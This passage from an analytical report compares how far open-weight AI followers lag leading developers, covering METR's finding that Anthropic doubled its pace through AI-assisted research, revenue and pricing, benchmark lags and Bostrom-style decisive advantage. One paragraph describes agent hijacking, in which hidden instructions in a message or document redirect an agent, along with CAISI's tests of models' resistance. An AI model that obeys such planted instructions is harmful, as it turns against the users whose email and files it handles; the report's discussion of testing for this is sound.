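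A stronger private model can also help its developer build the next one. To find out how much, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates in the table, which come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), rely heavily on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

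| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's version of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

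METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI help with research accounts for about 80% of the speedup. If the pace has doubled and the effects are additive, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life."

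Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Still, the redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks rivals could use what it has learned, as one would expect if followers catch up largely by copying ideas.

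Outsiders also learned late about the speedup from AI. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speedup at less than twofold. In a private version, it said the speedup was plausibly more than twofold, and METR calculated from that version's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a warning sign if AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own opinion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

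### Could a leader pull away unseen?

These findings suggest how a leader could get further ahead without outsiders noticing. It would use its best private model for research, build a better one sooner, and release only weaker or older versions. Followers would keep matching the public models on the usual schedule, so the measured lag would look normal. Mowshowitz points out that scores for public models alone can be read as a steady trend with one jump at Mythos. A lasting acceleration becomes clear only when the scores of internal models are included.

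An example with round numbers shows how much a normal-looking lag could hide. Suppose a leader and a follower both improve by 14 ECI points a year and the follower is eight points behind, which is a lag of about seven months. The leader then doubles its pace to 28 points a year while the follower's stays the same. After a year:

- The capability gap has grown from eight points to 8 + 28 − 14 = 22.
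- The follower is six points above the leader's starting level, which the leader passed 6/28 of a year, or 2.6 months, into the year.
- The lag is therefore 12 − 2.6 = 9.4 months.

The gap has almost tripled, but the lag is only about two and a half months longer. If the leader also started holding each model back for 114 days, as SemiAnalysis assumes for Mythos, outsiders would measure a lag of 5.7 months, and the follower would seem to be catching up even though it fell far behind that year.

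The weakest assumption here is that the follower's pace stays constant. Followers also use AI for research, as Moonshot did with an early version of K3, and they can rent the leaders' public models. A leader therefore gains only to the extent that its private model is better than the models its rivals can use.

Keeping a model private is also expensive. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a cycle in which revenue pays for more compute, and a model that nobody outside can use earns little revenue. A company that holds back its best model also risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't. SemiAnalysis finds that Anthropic and OpenAI have together released a model every 51 days on average since agents became the main use, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 213 days before that.

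The pressure to release seems to be strong even when a company's leaders want to go slower. Dario Amodei called on the industry in September to slow the improvement of AI models, but METR was finding at the time that his own company, Anthropic, had doubled its pace. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was also preparing what could be the largest stock market listing ever. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

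But a company might be able to earn the money without giving up its lead. Mills describes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Customers would pay for results without direct access to the model, so rivals would have less to distill. Anthropic and OpenAI already profit from models somewhat weaker than their best, and they can use the best ones for research.

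A hidden lead of a few months is likely, since Anthropic probably had one with Mythos. There is no comparable evidence for a hidden lead of years, which would require either both leading companies to keep passing up sales, or one of them to get so far ahead that it could earn enough from older models while the other released its best.

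## Prices and revenue in 2026: a short lag and a large sales lead

Moonshot told investors that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion in August 2026. Anthropic had reached that level around the start of 2025, so Moonshot was about 20 months behind in sales, although Kimi K3 was at most about six months behind in capability. AI revenue grows so fast that Anthropic was selling about 65 times as much as Moonshot in August 2026.

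### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

The table shows annualized revenue. The figures up to August come from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter. Anthropic's later figures come from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), and OpenAI's from *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

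| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $5.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $21 billion | $9 billion |
| July to August 2026 | Over $40 billion | $65 billion |
| End of September 2026 | About $50 billion | $71 billion |
| End of October 2026 | – | $81 billion |
| End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | – |

OpenAI was still ahead of Anthropic when OpenAI passed $25 billion in annualized revenue early in 2026, as Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Tops $25 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Anthropic Narrows Gap*. The two companies were about level by the end of March, and Anthropic then pulled away.

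The columns aren't strictly comparable. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share, according to You and Bye. This makes Anthropic look bigger relative to OpenAI than it is.

To annualize its revenue, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so one unusually good month can inflate the result. The figure can also include payments from customers Anthropic later finds broke its rules, presumably including some of the distillers. Anthropic's revenue under standard accounting rules was $17.0 billion for the third quarter, equivalent to $68 billion a year.

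OpenAI is a private company, and the leaked figures conflict. On September 29 Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Forlini's figure for about the same date, which comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, is $50 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* helps to decide between them. It puts the increase over the previous quarter at nearly 50%. A quarter's average falls at its midpoint, so if sales grew steadily, the annual rate at the end of September was about

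4 × $10 billion × √1.5 ≈ $49 billion

The lower figure fits much better, unless the higher one used a different definition of revenue.

### What the followers earn

Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022 and reached $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. That is less than 8% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 alone.

Moonshot has grown faster. Its annual recurring revenue was $200 million in April 2026 and $300 million in June, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). It then more than tripled by August, helped by the launch of K3. Moonshot was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year, according to *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026), from the Chinese outlet DoNews.

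You and Bye put the revenue of every dedicated model developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic below $1 billion a year, on figures from late 2025 or 2026, which gives an upper limit for DeepSeek and MiniMax. Their examples include Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI before SpaceX bought it. Since Western developers outside the top two also sold little, political distrust of China can't be the whole reason for the followers' low sales.

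Investors seem to expect the gap to narrow. *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, reported that Moonshot raised money in July at a US$35 billion valuation. That was about 117 times its annualized revenue in June. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic went public in November at $1.5 trillion. That was about 19 times its annualized revenue in October. DeepSeek was seeking a $59 billion valuation in June, according to *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026). Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its January listing to $65 billion in mid-July.

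### Why usage looks so different

Axios reported that in July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter by weekly tokens were Chinese open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of competing models.

That ranking is a poor guide to the whole market. A company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic or through its usual cloud provider, and people who use the ChatGPT app don't show up on OpenRouter. OpenRouter is most useful to developers who compare models and switch between them, and they probably care more about price than most customers do. The ranking also doesn't show how large a share the top five had.

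OpenRouter's ranking counts tokens, not money. Suppose open models handled 60% of all tokens at a tenth of the price of closed ones. Their share of spending would be

(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10) ≈ 13%

Other evidence confirms that open models are heavily used. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, according to SemiAnalysis. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison overstates Fireworks' relative size, because the dates are five months apart in a fast-growing market and OpenAI's figure leaves out ChatGPT.

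Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, found that OpenRouter's data on open models largely matched the other signs of adoption he tracks. OpenRouter's data may therefore be a fair guide to which open models are popular, even if it overstates their share relative to closed models.

Meanwhile, the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to about 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to Ehsan. Cheap open models were spreading over the same period, so probably many businesses use both Anthropic's models and open ones.

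### What the same capability costs

The UK AI Security Institute compared the cost of open and closed models in its cyber tests, using the developers' list prices from mid-2026. It calculated the cost per task only from tasks that both models solved every time.

| What the buyer gets | Closed model | Open model | Lag | Price drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solved task | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 | 4 months | 60% |
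| One solved task | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.28 | 5 months | 98% |
| A 100-million-token simulated attack | Opus 4.5, $85 | GLM-5.2, $46 | Just under 7 months | 46% |

Spread evenly over each lag, these drops come to about 20%, 53% and 8% a month. At those rates, prices would fall 15-fold, 9,000-fold and threefold over a year. The 9,000-fold figure is unrealistic because DeepSeek's low price came from a single large cut that it can't keep repeating.

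The price is better thought of as falling in steps. A simulated attack cost $85 with both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so Anthropic offered a better model without raising the price. The older level of capability stayed expensive until a follower matched it and charged less. The lag therefore determines how long the leader can charge its own price for a new capability, and how far the price then drops depends on what the follower charges.

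Followers' prices differ widely. The same 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, though V4 Pro didn't get as far in the attack. AISI cautions that real costs may vary, because it didn't run the open models on their developers' own services.

The solved tasks were easy for both models. On harder tasks, the cheaper model fails more often, which raises its cost per success.

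### Why buyers still pay for the leader

Someone usually has to check the work. If the buyer retries until an attempt succeeds, the average cost is

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / chance of success

Checking costs can change which model is cheaper to use. In a hypothetical harder task, Opus 4.6 succeeds 90% of the time and GLM-5.2 succeeds 60% of the time. At AISI's costs for the two models, each success costs $16.86 with Opus and $10.20 with GLM if an automatic test checks the work for free. If an expert spends $50 worth of time checking each attempt, a success costs $72 with Opus and $94 with GLM. Opus becomes cheaper per success once checking an attempt costs more than about $12, or ten minutes of work at $72 an hour. A model may also fail some tasks however often it tries, which would favor Opus even more.

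This explains why the followers do best in high-volume work that is easy to check, while a small difference in reliability is worth a lot in legal drafting or a large software project. Lambert adds that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. By the time followers make a task cheap, some buyers have already moved on to a harder one. Lambert still pays for the best model, although he is one of the best-known advocates of open ones.

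The SemiAnalysis staff who kept using Fable 5 after K3 beat it on the firm's tests said this was largely because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work, and partly because of Anthropic's products, such as its coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualized revenue since Claude Code's general release in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's tests, yet most experts trace the start of useful agents to Opus 4.5 because it was more reliable. A slightly better score didn't win OpenAI the market, so it is unlikely to win it for a follower.

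Security also matters to companies that let agents read their email and files. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in a message or document for the agent to carry out. None of the public attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to develop attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 withstood them longer than other open models but not as long as the American closed models.

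Legal risk probably also deters some buyers, given the American accusations of distillation and the proposal to sanction Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax. A company that builds its products on their models can't be sure it will always be allowed to pay for support or updates. But Chinese models have one advantage in trust because buyers can run them on their own servers, so that no data goes back to the developer and the developer can't change or withdraw the model.

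Buyers are also slow to switch. Lambert observes that companies often set up an open model once, find it good enough and never replace it. The same inertia probably helps the leaders keep customers who adopted their models first.

### The case that good enough wins

The opposing view is that most business uses of AI never needed the best model. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, and that the other 5% might go to OpenAI or Anthropic. Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, said use of open models had surged because the flagship models were "too expensive." If older capabilities become a commodity, the leading AI companies can charge a premium only for their newest ones, and only for a few months.

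If a company moves 95% of its queries to a model that is 50 times cheaper, the most that Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian thinks possible, its savings depend on what the other 5% costs.

| Cost of a hard query compared with a routine one | Saving on the total bill |
|---|---|
| The same | 93% |
| 10 times as much | 64% |
| 100 times as much | 16% |

An agent that works for hours on a software project can use 100 times as many tokens as a request to summarize an email. The investor's claim about 95% of queries could therefore be true even if the leaders kept most of the revenue.

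Anthropic's accounts show some pressure on prices, but not a collapse. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. It would have risen by about $6 billion without the lower prices, so they reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by roughly a tenth.

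Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable costs, fell from 19% to 15%. The company blames this mostly on compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long-term contracts. But lower prices may have contributed more than Anthropic implies. If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, the adjusted profit would have been about $3.1 billion instead of $2.5 billion, and the margin 17.4% instead of 14.5%. The true effect is probably smaller, because lower prices attract more use.

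It is hard to say how much of this the followers caused, because Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and Google, and newer models may be cheaper to run. OpenAI's difficulties in the autumn are weak evidence for the commodity argument. Its revenue was flat for two months and about 20% below its own target, which Forlini attributes at least partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over GPT-6.2 for coding. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October, when OpenAI's was barely growing, so customers were still willing to pay high prices for a model they liked.

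### Why some Chinese developers are becoming less open

Publishing a model's weights wins users quickly, but it also lets other companies sell the model without paying the developer. Customers who run Moonshot's K3 through Fireworks or a cloud provider don't need Moonshot's own service. Competition among open models is also fierce. Lambert notes that only the most successful find many users, and he expected small and mid-sized developers to turn to niches or other business plans.

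Alibaba has gone furthest and keeps its best models closed. Moonshot still publishes its weights but has found two ways to earn more from them. It sold access to K3 for 11 days before anyone could download the model, and to K3.1 Pro for 12. The K3 license also requires companies that host the model commercially to sign a separate agreement once they take in more than $20 million within 12 months. According to 杨, who cites Reuters, Moonshot was discussing a 30% share of revenue with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. On those terms, a cloud provider that sold $1 billion worth of K3 would pay Moonshot $300 million, as much as Moonshot's annualized revenue in June.

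Such terms would raise the price of open models, since hosts would have to recover the 30% from customers, but the increase would be small compared with the price differences that AISI found. Full closure would matter more, because buyers who choose Chinese models so they can run them privately would lose their main reason for choosing them, and the leaders would face competition only from a foreign company's online service.

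### Who has gained from the lead

Anthropic took in $28.5 billion in the six months to September 2026, a period about as long as the average open-weight lag by Epoch's strict measure. At that rate of sales, a model can be valuable without staying ahead for years, as long as the company has a better one ready when followers catch up.

Much of the money has gone to the companies that supply the leaders with compute. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, and has committed to spend $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Landymore, which is more than its third-quarter revenue. Early investors have also made large gains. Amazon's second-quarter results included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its stake in Anthropic.

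Customers can buy a new capability as soon as a leader releases it, and a few months later they can often buy it from a follower for half the price or less.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both ahead of every open-weight developer, but that lead has been worth far less to OpenAI in recent months. Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the autumn while OpenAI's stalled. A company gains less from such a lead when its customers prefer another leading company's model.

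## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares five advances by American leaders, four of which followers have matched. The compute figures are outside estimates, and Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP speculative.

| Advance | Match | Lag | Main route | Follower's training compute | How firm is the lag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | More compute, better data | 1.8 times the leader's | Fairly firm (13 to 16 months) |
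| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Copying a training idea | About a tenth | Firm in mathematics, but over 11 months on WeirdML |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | Efficient design, more training | About a seventh | Disputed (2 to 8 months) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 months | Larger model, efficient design | Unknown | Fairly firm (mostly 3 to 6 months) |
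| Cyber skills of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None by mid-October 2026 | Over 6 months | – | Unknown | A minimum only |

In the first four cases, a follower matched the leader's advance within months, but the obstacles differed. With GPT-4, the main obstacle was scale. Even Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, needed a year to match it, so secrecy can't have been the only cause of the delay. With o1, the obstacle was a hidden idea, and a company that already had a strong base model turned out to need few resources to carry it out.

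The developers of V4 Pro and K3 were trying to match frequent new releases, and they could buy answers from the leading models throughout. Nobody has measured how much training on such answers (distillation) contributed, so the table lists only the routes that the developers documented. Anthropic prevented distillation from Mythos Preview for two months by withholding the model.

There are only one or two cases of each kind, so it's hard to say which obstacle slows followers most. Later followers also had better published methods and more experience, so part of the 16-month lag behind GPT-4 may have been time spent learning to train at that scale, which only had to be done once.

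### Is the catch-up time halving?

SemiAnalysis argues that open models catch up in half the time with each new generation. It divides the period into three eras, each with its own tests. It uses simple word problems, trivia and short programming tasks for the early scaling era; tests such as AIME and Humanity's Last Exam for the reasoning era; and software engineering, web research and other long tasks for the agentic era. A model's composite score is the average of its scores relative to the best result in each era, which counts as 100.

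| Era | First leader | Open model that caught up | Composite score of the open model | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 86 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 78 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 56.3 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 72.4 | 6 months |

The 17 months run from GPT-3.5 Turbo's launch in March 2023. The initial gap also narrowed with each case. Llama 2-70B trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo by 35.8 points (39.9 to 75.7), while the original R1 trailed o1 by 12.1 points.

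The halving is less regular than it looks. From the reasoning era to the agentic era, the lag fell 44% if it went from 8.5 months to 4.8, but only 29% if it went to six. Six months is the better figure because GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on these tests and so was the actual leader. In the first era, SemiAnalysis counts DeepSeek-V3 (94.1) as having matched GPT-4o (95.5) in December 2024, seven and a half months after GPT-4o's release, which is a shorter lag than the 8.5 months of the reasoning era that followed.

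The trend also depends on which model is chosen as the first leader. On Epoch's index, Llama 2-70B scored 113.6 in July 2023, about level with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 113.0. By that measure, the first gap closed in under five months. Starting from GPT-4 instead gives a much longer first gap of 16 months.

SemiAnalysis acknowledges that the choice of leading models is subjective, that Humanity's Last Exam has known problems, and that developers can train for public tests.

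### The same question on one scale

Epoch AI's September 2026 scores make it possible to measure catch-up times without changing tests between eras. For each of these record-setting closed models, the table shows the first open-weight model with a higher score.

| Closed model | Released | First open-weight model to pass it | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | 16 months |
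| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Phi-4 | 6 months |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Kimi K3 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5 months |

The time followers took to catch up fell sharply once, after GPT-4. Since then it has varied between four and nine months with no clear trend. Small differences in score can change these times considerably. R1-0528 missed o1's score by 0.7 points, and if it had scored that much higher, the time for o1 would have been just over five months instead of seven.

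Other broad comparisons also show no steady decline in the lag. In Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post covering 18 benchmarks, the average lag is almost flat at just under five months. The coding lag fell from 15 months to one or two, but most of the others rose moderately. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. Open models were about seven months behind in September 2026 on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

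These results largely explain the disagreement. SemiAnalysis's agentic tests focus heavily on coding, where followers have gained most. The lag has probably shrunk for coding agents but not much for AI in general.

### When time and score disagree

When models improve faster, the same time lag produces a larger capability gap. Before reasoning training, models gained six ECI points a year, so a follower six months behind would have trailed by three points. Since then they have gained 14 points a year, so the same lag leaves a follower seven points behind.

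The frontier did speed up in this way. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. A follower with a constant lag would speed up too, but only after the lag had passed. Until then, its trend line would be less steep than the leader's.

This may partly explain why CAISI's trend lines for American and Chinese models diverge. CAISI fits a straight line to the scores of each country's best models over time, so the lines can spread apart even if the lag in months hardly changes. If the lines kept diverging long after the acceleration, that would mean the lag was growing too.

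Epoch's average lag and gap for open models are fairly steady. The lag went from three months to four, and the gap went from about seven points in the October 2025 estimate to eight in early 2026.

Epoch and CAISI agree closely on how far V4 Pro lagged the frontier. Epoch's September index gives it 149.2, just under the 150 of GPT-5, which was released eight and a half months before it. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months. V4 Pro was 12 points behind the frontier at its release, a larger gap than Epoch's average, partly because it wasn't the best open model. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 151.0.

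Even if the lag has really halved, followers may be no closer in capability. An eight-point gap amounted to 16 months at the old pace of progress but amounts to only seven at the new one.

All conversions into points face a serious objection. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so a small step on a benchmark may correspond to a large step in real ability, or the reverse. If he's right, nobody can say whether eight points in 2026 are the same distance as in 2023. Lags in months are safer because they require only that the test puts models in the right order. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the date on which a follower passes a leader.

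### What a lag means in task length

METR's time horizons express capability in a more familiar unit. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR calculates a horizon in three steps:

1. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. It has the AI model attempt each task six times.
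3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

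Between 2019 and 2025 the frontier horizon doubled every 196 days, according to METR (2026). More recently it has doubled every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The ratio between the leader's horizon and the follower's is

ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

The table converts several lags at the old and new rates of progress.

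| Lag | ECI points at 6 a year | ECI points at 14 a year | Horizon ratio, doubling every 196 days | Horizon ratio, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 3.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 8 months | 4.0 | 9.3 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 16 months | 8.0 | 18.7 | 5.6 | 22 |

The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. A follower four months behind would have a horizon of about 12.5 hours, and one eight months behind just under six hours.

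The longer lag is probably the better guide here, because METR keeps its tasks private and open models tend to be further behind on private tests. A lag of ten months, the upper end of the range for private tests in *How far behind are open models?*, would make the ratio almost seven.

The ratios are more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an error that changes all horizons by the same factor cancels out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Errors in those times could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If the 3.6-month doubling time is equally robust, a four-month lag corresponds to a 2.0- to 2.4-fold difference in horizon, and an eight-month lag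 to a 4.1- to 5.5-fold difference.

ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well. Long tasks are also the hardest to time. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January 2026 task set that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest.

Real jobs are also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier work, so a horizon ratio of 4.7 doesn't mean the leader's model is 4.7 times as useful.

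### What the comparisons leave out

Each lag above is for the fastest follower, which has often been a different company from one case to the next. Other followers were much slower. On Epoch's September index, Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 142.5 in April 2026, a level that o1 had passed 16 months earlier. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was 14 months behind in June. The fastest follower is the right one to measure for a leader that wants to know when it will face a rival. A government or company that plans to be a fast follower should expect a longer lag, unless it has reason to think it will be the fastest.

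Averages of completed matches also omit advances that nobody has matched yet. Leaving out Mythos Preview's cyber skills, for example, makes followers look faster.

Release dates add a lot of noise. K3 passed Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex all at once when it came out, so this one release gives catch-up times of eight, seven and five months. The capability gap can also change within weeks. On October 23, 2026, Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of every other closed model he listed. By December 4 it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap widened because the leaders had released new models.

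This makes it risky to extrapolate from a few good months. The full title of Doubleword's post predicted that a frontier open model would come out on December 3, 2026. On that day the best open model was 93 days behind, by Raschka's count.

The choice of tests also affects measured catch-up times, though less obviously. People usually write a benchmark for a new skill after a leader has shown that the skill matters, so followers look especially weak at first, then especially strong once they have trained for it. Catch-up times based on these benchmarks measure how long followers took to reproduce the last advance, by which time a leader may be working on something the tests don't cover.

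SemiAnalysis notes that Anthropic never competed for the top scores on the reasoning tests because it was turning Claude into a coding agent. Anyone who judged Anthropic by those tests would have taken it for a follower. R1-0528 closed the reasoning gap in May 2025, the same month that Anthropic made Claude Code generally available.

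## What a lag of months implies for an economic lead

The economic lead implied by the measured lags depends on how fast AI makes the leader grow. A four-month lead is worth little in a world economy that grows by 3% a year, but it could be worth a great deal in one that doubles every few months.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* whether one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage," meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely. His answer depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from human-level ability to far beyond it. If that takes hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it takes years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

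If takeoff lasts about a year, a lead of months could be enough. In Bostrom's hypothetical example, AI takes nine months to get from human level to contributing more to its own improvement than people do, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would then finish three months before its rival reached the nine-month point.

### How long earlier leads lasted

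To see what lead is realistic, Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | First | Lead over the other superpower |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic (fission) bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Hydrogen (fusion) bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months |
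| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

The AI lags since 2024, mostly four to nine months, are within this range. Spies, published research and the knowledge that the technology could be built often helped the country that was behind. Even a long lead didn't guarantee much. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, but it didn't gain control over the Soviet Union.

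Ordinary technologies have spread between countries far more slowly. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, although newer technologies spread faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, which fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000.

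A lag of 45 years can produce a large economic lead even when growth is slow. At 2% a year, the leader's output grows 2.4-fold in that time. In an earlier draft of their paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated that differences in when countries adopt technologies explain at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. For an eight-month lag to produce the same 2.4-fold lead, output would have to double about every six months.

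These studies date a technology's arrival from when a country starts using it, whereas the AI lags measure how long a rival takes to build something as good. People in most countries can use a new American model on the day it comes out. How much they use it may matter more than how soon they get it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies but falling further behind in how widely they use them. According to Fink and colleagues, developing economies use technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

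### Why half of world output matters

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, turned Bostrom's question into an economic one. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative, he asks whether the leading country in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone.

When all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. Davidson thinks this could end once AI and robots can do nearly all kinds of work, because a country could then turn its output into more labor. More robots and computers would produce more output, which would pay for still more of them, and growth would keep speeding up. Most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth that much. Davidson illustrates the idea with this formula:

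Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, and its growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose a group of countries with 60% of world output starts out growing at 30% a year, and the rest of the world, cut off from them, starts at 20%. After three years, the larger group's output has grown tenfold and the smaller group's 2.5-fold, raising the larger group's share to 86%.

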